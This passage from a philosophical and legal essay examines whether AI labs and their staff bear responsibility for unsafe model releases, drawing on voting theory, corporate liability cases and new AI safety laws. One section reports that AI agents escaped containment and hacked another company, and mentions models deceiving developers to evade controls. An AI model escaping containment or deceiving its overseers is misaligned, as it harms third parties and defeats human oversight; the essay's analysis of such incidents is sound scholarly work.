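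This developmental argument gives outsiders a reason to treat the lab as responsible, but it doesn't show that the lab deserved blame when they first blamed it. Blaming the lab could also backfire, because executives who find that critics always blame "the company" may prefer to leave it unclear who makes the decisions.

*The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* makes a more general argument about incentives. People who do harm at work often have decent excuses, such as not knowing the effects, following precedent, or fearing for their jobs. If we accept these excuses and also refuse to blame the company, people can set up companies to do profitable harm and get away with it. List's warning applies here too, since blaming companies might be useful even if they don't deserve it. Pettit's point about incentives therefore depends on the argument that companies are fit for blame.

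### What a vote makes each voter responsible for

Whether there is a gap in the launch review depends on what makes a voter responsible for a result. Lawyers and philosophers often start with the but-for test, under which an act causes a result only if the result would not have happened without it. Suppose a board of three approves a reckless launch by two votes to one. Either of the two who voted yes could have stopped it, so both caused it. If the vote is unanimous, no member could have stopped the launch alone, so by this test nobody caused it. Board members would then be able to avoid blame by making sure that everybody agrees.

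Braham and van Hees avoid this by using the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the result. Two votes are enough to approve the launch, so any board member's vote is sufficient together with one other, and the other vote would not be sufficient alone. Each of the three votes was therefore a cause of the unanimous decision.

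Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for a harm only if the person contributed to it, could act intentionally and tell right from wrong, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a contributor. The alternative did not have to prevent the harm. A member of the unanimous board could have voted no and would then have contributed nothing to the launch, so "my vote made no difference" does not excuse them.

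In the launch review, A found fault only with the capabilities. If A had also voted against the safeguards, the safeguards would have failed the review and the lab would not have launched. B and C could each have stopped the launch alone too. So even by the but-for test, each of the three caused the launch, although all three opposed it.

But A could have blocked the launch only by reporting that something didn't work while believing that it did. Pettit thinks the reviewers are not to blame, which leaves a gap in responsibility that only the lab can fill. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, called such conclusions "too quick". In a later paper, they explain the gap as a "normative void", which exists only if there is a moral rule against voting tactically. They think tactical voting is a reasonable option in a committee. If so, A, B and C are all responsible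 and there is no gap.

Suppose A is right about all three conditions, and B and C each judge each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently. The lab then launches about 3.7% of the time if A votes sincerely, and about 1.6% of the time if A votes no on everything. A's two false answers therefore reduce the chance of a launch by about two percentage points, which matters a lot if the model could kill thousands of people and little if the worst outcome is brief embarrassment.

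The lies also do harm. Engineers might spend months repairing safeguards that work, and the next review might rely on a finding that its author never believed. If all the reviewers vote tactically, the form will show only who wants to launch. The lab would then effectively be voting on the launch, even though it had decided to vote on the conditions instead. So a reviewer who answered honestly, without knowing how the others would vote, seems to have a good excuse for their vote.

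That excuse doesn't cover what the reviewers do after the vote, when they can see that all of them oppose the launch. A can stand by every answer on the form and still tell whoever acts on it that all three reviewers oppose releasing the model. If they all keep quiet, they are to blame for their silence. If they speak up and an executive launches anyway, the executive is an obvious candidate for blame. The table of votes therefore leaves a real gap in blame only if nobody had a chance to object between the count and the launch, or if everyone had a good reason not to.

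### Can a procedure guarantee that someone is responsible?

An organisation might try to prevent such cases through the design of its decision procedures. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) studies procedures in which at least three people vote on a list of yes-or-no criteria and a fixed rule turns the results into a decision. No individual can override everyone else on a criterion. The voters know the rule, may vote however they like, and do not know how the others will vote. On the paper's account, a voter is not responsible for a decision if they "maximally avoided" it, which roughly means that no other vote would have been at least as good at preventing that decision however the others voted, and better in some cases.

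In the launch review, the safest way to oppose a launch is to vote no on everything. None of the three did this, so all are responsible. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that a void is impossible if the decision rule is monotonic, meaning that a yes on a given criterion never counts for a decision in some circumstances and against it in others. They also show that when a simple majority settles each criterion, a procedure that rules out voids ensures that a majority of the group is responsible for every decision.

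Voids can appear when the rule is not monotonic, even if everyone is free to vote tactically. In one example, three experts advise a government on a farming policy. The government should adopt it only if it creates no significant inequality among farmers and produces a food surplus if the country needs one and no surplus if it doesn't. All three experts find that the policy would create no inequality but would produce a surplus that nobody needs. The government rejects the policy, and this turns out to be a mistake. No expert had a vote that would clearly have made rejection less likely. Denying that there would be a surplus would have made it less likely if the others also thought the country didn't need one, but more likely if they thought it did.

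A lab would run into the same problem if it approved release plans only when the filters' strictness matched the model's danger. But maximal avoidance concerns how people vote, not how they form their opinions. If the reviewers never read the test results, they are to blame for that, however they voted.

Braham and van Hees prove a more general limit, for decisions with at least three possible outcomes. They consider three properties:

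- Non-dictatorship: nobody can force every possible outcome regardless of what the others do.
- Completeness: there are no voids, so for every feature of an outcome at least one person is responsible.
- Uniformity: everyone who is responsible for some feature of an outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.

Any procedure without a dictator allows either harm for which nobody is responsible or fragmented responsibility, with different people responsible for different parts of the result.

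Their example of fragmentation is a hiring committee, but a release decision can have the same structure. Suppose three people choose between releasing a model to everyone, releasing it to selected customers, and delaying it. Each option gets one vote, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of full release. The person who voted for selective release shares responsibility for the model being released at all, because a vote for delay would have made that less likely. The person who voted for delay is not responsible for the release, but shares responsibility for the lab's failure to choose selective release, which would have won with their vote. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

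Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation to avoid voids and dictators. Under fragmentation, though, people who had equal influence beforehand can end up with unequal blame, and those who want to shirk it can argue about which feature of the outcome mattered most. Braham and van Hees had earlier thought voids unlikely in committees, but they are less reassured about other settings. If two friends forget to agree on a meeting place and go to different places, each may have had no better strategy at the time, so perhaps neither is to blame. It matters more that nobody is responsible when such a failure to coordinate causes serious harm.

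Braham and van Hees discuss only individuals and set aside whether groups can be responsible, though they say their theorem could be read as showing the limits of an individualist approach.

Two theorems from 2025 use a stricter definition of responsibility. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. Diffusion occurs when two or more people are responsible for the same outcome. For example, if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, each can blame the other for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto.

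Naumov and Tao prove that if people act in turn and know all the earlier moves, only an "elected dictatorship" can rule out diffusion of responsibility. In an elected dictatorship, the process always reaches a point where one person alone can choose any of the possible outcomes. If only two people take part, one of them must have this power from the start.

Responsibility gaps are a separate problem from diffusion, and *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) considers both. Setting an order for decisions can sometimes close a gap. For example, a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles must present a man and a woman in the same colour. If they choose from three colours independently, they may all differ, and nobody could have guaranteed a match. If the two men choose first, Ann can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible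 if the team fails.

But an order doesn't always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. Suppose the prisoner is innocent but the board refuses. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused too. The governor had no power to overrule the board. On this definition, nobody is responsible for the execution.

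Suppose a lab requires approval from its head of safety and then from its chief executive. If both approve a reckless launch, both are responsible, because either could have stopped it. If the head of safety blocks a harmless model, neither is responsible for the delay, because neither could have guaranteed a launch. Requiring both approvals therefore makes two people responsible for recklessness but may leave nobody responsible for excessive caution. A lab that worries much more about recklessness might be happy with that.

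Jiang and Naumov also prove that it is computationally hard to check whether a procedure described by a logical formula allows gaps or diffusion, even when everyone acts once and in a fixed order. This is a problem for procedures with very many participants, but a lab with four signatories can go through the cases by hand.

The definitions disagree even about simple votes. The table lists who is responsible for a launch under each definition when three people vote secretly and at the same time, assuming tactical voting is acceptable.

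| Test | Board approves 3–0 | Board approves 2–1 | Launch review, by condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing this person's vote alone would have stopped the launch | Nobody | The two in favour | All three |
| This person contributed and had a safer vote available | All three | The two in favour | All three |
| This person could have guaranteed that there was no launch | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

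By the test in the last row, no one is ever responsible for the result of a secret majority vote, because the other two voters can always outvote you. Naumov and Tao note that paper ballots can avoid diffusion without a dictator, but in this case they avoid it by leaving a gap. Guaranteed prevention is useful for deciding who should have which powers, but it seems a bad test of blame. People who vote for something terrible are surely responsible for it, even if voting against it might not have stopped it.

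### Do only people act?

Some critics think a company cannot be to blame because it cannot act at all. Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983, in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do*, that an act is yours, in the sense that matters for blame, only if you form the intention and carry it out with a body under your direct control. In a company, people do both, so the act is never the company's own. David Rönnegard's 2013 article, *How Autonomy Alone Debunks Corporate Moral Agency*, argues that a company lacks autonomy. Even if it had intentions, it could not decide for itself whether to act on them, because the decision always lies with people who could refuse.

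Pettit can fall back on the view that anything that behaves like an agent is an agent, whatever it is made of. A common objection is that a company is just a web of contracts, like a market, and markets don't think or act. Pettit replies that animals and trees are both made of cells, but only animals are agents. Similarly, companies have a decision-making structure that markets lack.

This is a good reply to the comparison with markets but a weaker one to Velasquez, who can accept that a company behaves like an agent and still deny that it performs any act of its own. People can be to blame for more than what their own bodies do directly, since a person who hires an arsonist is to blame for the fire. But hiring the arsonist is that person's own act, whereas everything a company does is also done by somebody else. The dispute therefore depends on whether a responsible agent must perform some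 acts that are nobody else's. If it must, no voting procedure or board structure can make a lab responsible, and a lab can neither make nor break a safety commitment.

Other individualists think, without relying on any theory of action, that most apparent gaps disappear once we expect enough of the people involved. Someone who acts through a large organisation can do far more harm than they could alone, so they ought to take more care. If a program has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming each user, a hobbyist who gives it to ten friends can reasonably ignore the risk, but a product manager who gives it to a hundred million people should expect it to seriously harm about a hundred of them.

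Leaders are also responsible for the rules. Somebody designed a launch review that can approve a model even when every reviewer objects. Philosophers and legal scholars have written about this problem for decades, and one extra line on the form, requiring a pause if all the reviewers oppose the launch, would have prevented it. On this view, the person with the authority to add that line is to blame. If the public blames the lab's "culture" instead, that person keeps their job and the form may stay the same.

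This is probably the right way to start investigating any real accident, and I expect it to close most gaps, though it may not close all of them. The form's designer might have left years ago, after doing a reasonable job for a lab with weaker models. Knowledge of the problem might be split between departments that each behaved sensibly given what they knew. We can always raise the standard of care until somebody has failed to meet it, but that would repeat the mistake List warns about, this time with individuals, because wanting someone to blame isn't evidence against the designer any more than it is against the lab.

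### Guilt without feelings

Blame is partly an attempt to make wrongdoers see what they have done and feel bad about it. A company has no feelings, so blaming it might be pointless. The philosopher Christopher Thompson makes a subtler objection, which Piovarchy discusses. Thompson accepts that a company can believe it has broken a norm and can apologise. But he argues that guilt is directed at oneself and care at other people, whereas a company's attitudes are directed only at propositions, such as "we broke the law". A company can therefore express remorse without caring about anybody. On his view, we should stop treating companies as members of the moral community and instead manage them, much as some philosophers think we should manage psychopaths.

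Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess defend corporate guilt in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, a paper from the 2010s. They think what matters about guilt is what it does. A person who feels guilty recognises that they have done wrong, wants to make amends, and becomes less likely to do it again. A company can have states that play the same part. Suppose a lab releases a model too early, admits the mistake before anyone forces it to, compensates the victims, and gives its safety team a veto, which it respects even when doing so is expensive. On Björnsson and Hess's account, the lab can have something that functions as guilt, whether or not it has conscious experiences.

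Functional guilt at least lets us tell a sincere corporate apology from mere public relations, which is most of what outsiders need. It does not fully answer Thompson, who thinks that victims want the wrongdoer to care, not just to act as if it did. Piovarchy mentions a possible response, which is to treat caring as valuing something and acting accordingly. On this view, a company that buys safety equipment for its workers at the expense of long-term profits cares about them. Anyone who thinks that care requires feeling will find this unsatisfying, but they should probably also say that a person who makes amends out of duty, without feeling, has not really responded to blame, which seems harsh.

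Piovarchy thinks a company's lack of care might itself be what we blame it for. Suppose the founders of ACME write its rules so that the company cannot consider any environmental reason against making a profit. ACME then fells a forest and poisons the groundwater. Because it could not have decided otherwise, it seems to fail Pettit's control condition and so to have an excuse, but the villagers who drink the water are unlikely to accept it.

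Piovarchy instead adopts an attributionist theory, on which an agent is to blame if its act expresses an objectionable judgement about what counts as a reason. ACME acts on the judgement that poisoning people is no reason to stop, which is objectionable even if ACME could never have judged differently. A company that pollutes because the government forces it to, or because it cannot know that a chemical is toxic, expresses no such judgement and so still has an excuse.

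One could instead blame ACME's founders, or trace the company's fault back to a time when it could still have changed its rules. Piovarchy argues that tracing gets the amount of blame wrong. Someone who tries heroin once, knowing that it is addictive, is not fully to blame for everything they later do as an addict. The villagers are also angry about the poisoned water, not about a drafting decision made years earlier. Blaming the founders seems more promising to me than Piovarchy allows, at least while they are alive. But if they are dead and the company is still poisoning the water, the villagers can still blame the company under Piovarchy's theory.

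### Who pays when a company is to blame?

Even if a company deserves blame, punishing it tends to hurt other people. A fine comes out of the shareholders' money, and the company may then lay off staff, including a researcher who warned against the launch. Pettit makes this objection harder to answer by writing that blaming a corporation in effect blames the members who sustain it, which looks unfair if those members include the researcher.

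People can be harmed by a penalty without being at fault. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feinberg allowed that a whole group can be liable even though not all of its members are at fault. A researcher may lose a bonus because the lab did wrong, just as a criminal's family may lose its income when the criminal goes to prison, but this doesn't make the researcher or the family guilty. The loss may still be unfair, which is a reason to prefer penalties that fall on the people who had power, but not a reason to think the lab did nothing wrong.

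Another objection is that blaming a company is useless even if it deserves blame, because we can already blame the guilty individuals and make the company pay for the damage without morally criticising it. This would be convincing if every serious corporate wrong had enough guilty individuals behind it. If some do not, demanding only compensation means treating a reckless launch as an expensive accident, which a rich enough lab can budget for.

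### Companies that other people shaped

Most of a company's goals and procedures come from its founders, investors and regulators. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, consider how this affects the blame a company deserves. They start from a dispute about individuals. In a thought experiment by Alfred Mele, a dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace a philosopher's values with those of a more industrious colleague. Historicists think the philosopher is not responsible for what the new values lead her to do. Structuralists think her responsibility depends only on her psychology when she acts, however she came to have it.

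If outside influence always excused an agent, hardly any company could be to blame for anything. Under Michael McKenna's strict version of historicism, agents are responsible for acting on values they cannot shed only if they had a chance to examine and endorse those values. A new company whose founding charter fixed its purpose would not have had that chance. Outsiders can also influence a company's decisions without changing its values, by rewriting its procedures and reporting lines. In one of Collins and de Haan's cases, an organisation that has long put its workers' safety first goes into involuntary administration through no fault of its own.

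Collins and de Haan think we have to give up group responsibility, give up historicism, or revise historicism. They favour revising it, with new conditions on manipulation that fit organisations as well as people. A company's past would then still affect whether it is responsible, but being designed by somebody else would not automatically excuse it.

Two hypothetical labs release the same unsafe model under the same weak rules. In the first, a hostile investor took control last month and deleted the release threshold. In the second, the lab's own executives weakened the threshold over two years because it kept delaying products. A structuralist has to blame the labs equally, but a historicist can blame the second lab more and hold the investor responsible for much of what the first one did. The historicist view seems right to me when the release comes within a month of the takeover. If the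 first lab still has no threshold two years later, and its board has had every opportunity to restore it, the takeover excuses the lab much less.

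## How does the law hold a company liable apart from its staff?

The capsize of the Herald of Free Enterprise, Pettit's example of a case where a company was at fault, also showed how poorly English criminal law dealt with such companies. On 6 March 1987 the ferry left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized within minutes. The disaster killed 193 people, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*.

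The assistant bosun responsible for closing the doors was asleep. The chief officer, who was supposed to make sure they closed, had left the car deck. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut because nobody had reported a problem. Some of the company's captains had asked for a warning light, but managers on shore mocked the idea. One asked whether the captains needed a light to know whether the crewman in charge of the doors was awake and sober. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the whole company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness".

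In 1989 prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries and seven individuals with manslaughter. The court rejected the company's argument that only a human being can commit manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in October 1990. The judge, Sir Michael Turner, ruled that there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, as the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reported. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

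A jury could convict the company only if it found someone senior enough to count as the company guilty of manslaughter. Sloppiness throughout the company was not enough. Turner also refused to add together smaller failings by several people.

Even a rule more favorable to prosecutors might not have led to a conviction. Prosecutors had to show that a prudent mariner would have seen an obvious and serious risk that the ship would sail with its doors open. The company's captains testified that this risk had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described different precautions but didn't call the company's system obviously dangerous. If courts judge a company by the habits of its industry, they can do little when the whole industry is careless. AI labs could benefit in the same way if courts compare them only with one another.

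### Whose mind is the company's?

The identification doctrine, the rule that protected P&O, treats the acts and thoughts of a few people at the top of a company as the company's own. The leading case, from 1971, concerned a misleading price in a Tesco supermarket. Lord Reid, one of the judges, said of a senior person acting within their role, "He is an embodiment of the company". The branch manager was too junior to embody Tesco, so Tesco could blame the manager and escape conviction.

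The doctrine works well enough for very small companies. The first English conviction of a company for manslaughter came in 1994, after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The managing director more or less was the company, so convicting the director meant convicting the company. The Law Gazette explained that in a large company, several directors might each know "a few jigsaw pieces" of an obvious risk, and the company would be innocent. Families bereaved by the ferry disaster pointed out that a board could protect its company by making none of its members responsible for safety. A lab that never settles who decides whether its safeguards are sufficient would have the same protection.

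The courts had a chance to change the rule after a train crash at Southall, in west London, in 1997. A high-speed train passed warning signals and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The high-speed train had only one driver, and both devices that should have prevented the crash were off. Prosecutors argued that the train company had its own duty to run trains safely and could be guilty of manslaughter whichever employees had failed. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), holding that the company could be convicted only if an identified individual was guilty. Like Turner, the judges refused to add up minor failings by different people to establish the company's guilt.

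Yet the train company had already pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence, and the trial judge had fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management". Health and safety law places some duties directly on the employer. The Court of Appeal discussed an earlier case in which a steel platform collapsed and killed a worker at British Steel. The company argued that its senior managers had taken reasonable care, but that was no defence, because the company itself had a duty to protect people and had failed. English courts could therefore already convict a company without finding an executive guilty, if Parliament had put the duty on the company.

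### Adding employees together

American federal law makes it much easier to convict a company. Under vicarious liability, a company is guilty if any employee commits a crime within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909, in a case about a railway whose managers paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. The employee can be junior, and courts have convicted companies even when the employee was disobeying instructions. If one engineer at a lab lied to a federal agency to speed up a launch, the lab could be guilty even though its executives had forbidden lying.

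Vicarious liability still requires an employee who committed a crime, and sometimes no employee knew enough to commit one. In the Bank of New England case, a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The bank was legally required to report withdrawals of that size but did not. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. An appeals court upheld 31 convictions in 1987. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their staff, so a company cannot plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had put that knowledge together.

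This collective knowledge doctrine gives a strange result in the launch review. Suppose A, B and C are each right about the fault they found. Under the doctrine, the lab then knows that the capabilities are too dangerous, the safeguards fail and the security is inadequate. But the lab voted that all three were acceptable. On Pettit's account, a group's judgement is the one it acts on, so the lab believes the opposite of what it knows under the doctrine.

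The doctrine therefore treats a company more as a store of information than as an agent. It may still be fair to convict a company that should have put its information together, but then its real fault is that it didn't. For this reason, some American courts are wary of the doctrine. In 2010, an appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury combine pieces of innocent knowledge from different employees to find that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. In the Bank of New England case, prosecutors also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, and the court relied partly on evidence that the bank didn't care about its reporting duties.

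### Fault in the way a company is run

In 2007 Parliament removed the need to find one guilty person before convicting an organisation over a death. Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, in force since April 2008, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct falls far below what one could reasonably expect of it. The jury may consider whether "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" encouraged the failure or made people tolerate it. Sheen's report on the ferry company largely describes such practices. A court can fine a guilty organisation and order it to correct the practices behind the death.

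A company's liability for corporate manslaughter is not "contingent on the guilt of one or more individuals", according to the official *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes*. Individuals can't commit this offence, but they can still be charged with ordinary manslaughter.

Individuals still matter, because the way senior management runs things must be a substantial element in the breach. Senior management includes everyone with a significant role in running the organisation or a substantial part of it. This group is wider than the few people whose guilt could count as the company's under the old rule, and no senior manager has to be guilty of a crime. But in a small firm, the person supervising a dangerous job may also be a senior manager. The law firm Michelmores argues that small businesses therefore face prosecution for failures of basic supervision,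 though the drafters surely had more fundamental failures in mind.

Prosecutors must also prove what caused the death. After an explosion killed four workers at a wood mill in Cheshire, the courts acquitted the company because they could not exclude an innocent cause, as Pinsent Masons' *Acquittals highlight high bar to UK corporate manslaughter prosecution* explains. A case against a lab could be harder still. If someone used its model to make a poison and deliberately killed someone with it, prosecutors would have to show that the lab's bad management caused the death and that the lab owed the victim a duty of care. English law recognises a duty to protect strangers from deliberate harm by others only in limited circumstances.

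| Rule | What a court must find | Is the company treated as an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A guilty person senior enough to embody the company | No, it takes on that person's fault |
| Vicarious liability | A guilty employee acting within their job | No, it takes on that employee's fault |
| Collective knowledge | Employees who knew the relevant facts between them | Partly, since it knows things no employee knows, but it need not have used them |
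| Organisational fault | Activities run far below a reasonable standard | Mostly, since it has its own duty and breaches it through its own practices |

The last rule comes closest to Pettit's view, but a court can apply it without accepting that view, because jurors don't have to ask whether the organisation can make moral judgements. Lord Hoffmann, in a 1995 case that the Court of Appeal quotes at length, thought judges could avoid such questions. A fund manager had bought shares without the board's knowledge, and the law required the company to disclose the purchase once the company knew of it. Hoffmann held that the company knew as soon as the manager did, since otherwise the law would be useless. He said the issue was "one of construction rather than metaphysics", meaning it depended on how to read the statute.

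A reductionist like Ludwig could accept every conviction under the 2007 Act as Hoffmann would, as the result of a useful rule for holding companies liable when people run them badly. The law therefore doesn't prove that companies are agents. But the history suggests that it is hard to describe what was wrong with the ferry company by looking for a single culprit.

### Turning a promise into a duty

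The new AI laws follow the health and safety model and put duties directly on the company. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Its main duties apply to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework.

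The framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The company must describe its thresholds, its safeguards, how it reviews them before releasing a model, and how its internal governance ensures that it carries out these processes. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

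A company must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The law also protects employees who report dangers.

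Because SB 53 requires a lab to "comply with" its framework, a lab that ignores it now breaks the law, whereas in 2024 it would have broken only a promise. California doesn't have to find a guilty employee to hold the lab liable, just as prosecutors didn't have to find a guilty executive at British Steel. The duty also remains after everyone who wrote the framework has left. Legally, then, the promise belongs to the company, though philosophers still disagree about who owns it.

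This may not cover every promise a lab makes. OpenAI and Anthropic keep voluntary policies alongside the documents they use to meet their legal duties. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, breaking it probably doesn't breach the duty to comply. The lab still can't mislead the public about it, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

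That ban has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which again raises the problem of whose state of mind counts as the company's. Suppose a lab's chief executive sincerely announces that a model passed every required test, but an evaluator knows that one test was never run. The lab spoke in good faith under the identification doctrine, but under the collective knowledge doctrine it knew that the statement was false. A court might do better to ask whether the lab acted reasonably in making the announcement without checking with its evaluators.

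### Enforcement so far

SB 53's reporting rules soon proved narrow. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Before signing SB 53, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by the law's author, Scott Wiener. Pho reports that Wiener thinks the veto was a mistake.

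In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the incident, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not establish that OpenAI broke any law. Bonta and a state senator have since proposed a bill to slow down AI development, which includes "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

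New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue. Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's duties start on 1 January 2027, so New York has had nothing to enforce yet.

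The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, companies offering such models in the EU have had to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

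In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to show that they meet these duties. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and give it to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. The Code calls for companies to file an initial report within five days if a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. A lab might therefore have to report a hack to European officials but not to officials in California.

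The Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, so European courts also have to decide when a company is at fault. The EU's highest court ruled on a similar requirement in data protection law in 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen. It held that regulators can fine a company without first identifying an individual who committed the breach, even if management did not know about it. If courts read the AI Act in the same way, the Commission could fine a lab without finding a guilty executive of the kind needed in the ferry case.

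### The advantage of a vague promise

Suppose two labs in California have models that could help a novice make a pathogen. The first lab's framework says that it will not release such a model until outside testers have tried for four weeks to break its safeguards and failed. The second lab's framework says that it will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk. Both release their models after three weeks of testing. The first lab has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though they did the same thing. The first lab's lawyer would therefore have good reason to suggest removing the four-week requirement from its framework.

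Conditions that depend on the company's own beliefs give it similar protection. If a statutory framework used Anthropic's condition about having a significant lead over competitors, the attorney general might have to prove what the company believed about its rivals before showing that it broke its promise.

SB 53 does put some pressure on companies with vague frameworks. They have to address each topic on the law's list and publish reasons for material changes, so deleting "four weeks" would at least attract attention. But the law sets no minimum standard for the approach a company describes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats how detailed frameworks should be as a question California still has to settle. It defends the basic design, in which companies write their own rules and the government checks their claims, because the companies have much of the relevant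 expertise and AI changes quickly. That is a good reason not to write "four weeks" into a statute, but a weaker reason to accept "appropriate" in a company's framework, since a state can't check much against a promise that vague.

A law can also make vague promises less advantageous to a company by adding a duty that doesn't depend on them. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. The EU does impose such a duty, since a company must mitigate systemic risks however modest its framework is. The EU's Code also asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk. Under such a duty, however, officials have to judge whether a lab's safeguards are good enough, often with less expertise than the lab.

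California's penalties are probably too small to push labs towards vague language on their own. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and an even smaller share for the largest labs. A court ruling that a lab had broken its own safety promise could harm the lab much more by damaging its reputation, and vague wording also protects against that.

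## Does joining a lab bind a researcher's own judgement?

California can seek a penalty from a lab that ignores its own safety framework, whatever the staff think of that framework. Each researcher still has to decide whether to follow it. A manager might tell a researcher to hold back a new model because it has crossed one of the framework's thresholds, when the researcher has studied the test results, thinks the threshold is badly designed, and is confident that the model is safe. Fear of losing their job might make the researcher comply, but does the instruction also give them a moral reason to?

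### Wolff's case against obedience

In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970), the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that no instruction can by itself bind a person's judgement. Wolff was writing about governments, but the argument applies to anyone who gives orders.

Wolff defines authority as the right to be obeyed, and obeying as doing what someone tells you because they told you to. A thief with a gun has power over you but no such right. Persuasion isn't authority either. A researcher who changes their mind when a manager points out a test result they missed is responding to the evidence, and would have done the same if a friend had pointed it out.

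Wolff also thinks that people who can reason about their choices have a duty to work out what they ought to do. They have to gather facts, examine their motives, predict results and question their principles. They can take advice if they check the reasoning themselves, as a mathematician follows another's proof, rather than trusting it like an explorer's report of a place they have never seen. People who obey leave this work to someone else and so give up their autonomy, though they remain responsible for what they do.

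If people always have this duty, nobody is ever obliged to do something merely because a government or a lab has ordered it. People can still have good reasons to obey. On a sinking ship, Wolff would follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats, because disobedience would cause confusion. But he would also follow a passenger's orders if everyone else was following them, so the captain's rank makes no difference.

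The researcher could withhold the model for a similar reason, because defying the rest of the lab would throw it into chaos. That would satisfy Wolff, but outsiders could not rely on it much, because the model stays withheld only as long as enough people at the lab decide each time that compliance is best.

Wolff's standard is also very hard to meet in a lab. A biologist who tests whether models help with pathogens can't check the cybersecurity results or the security of the servers, and has to trust colleagues on both. Wolff partly concedes this when he accepts that patients reasonably put themselves in a doctor's hands, and wonders whether it is ever reasonable not to do so in a world of technical expertise. But if it is sometimes reasonable to give up one's autonomy, the duty to keep it can't be absolute, and we need to know when to defer.

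### Raz's answer

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of when to defer. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His solution, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate if it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017) sets out three conditions in *The Service Conception*.

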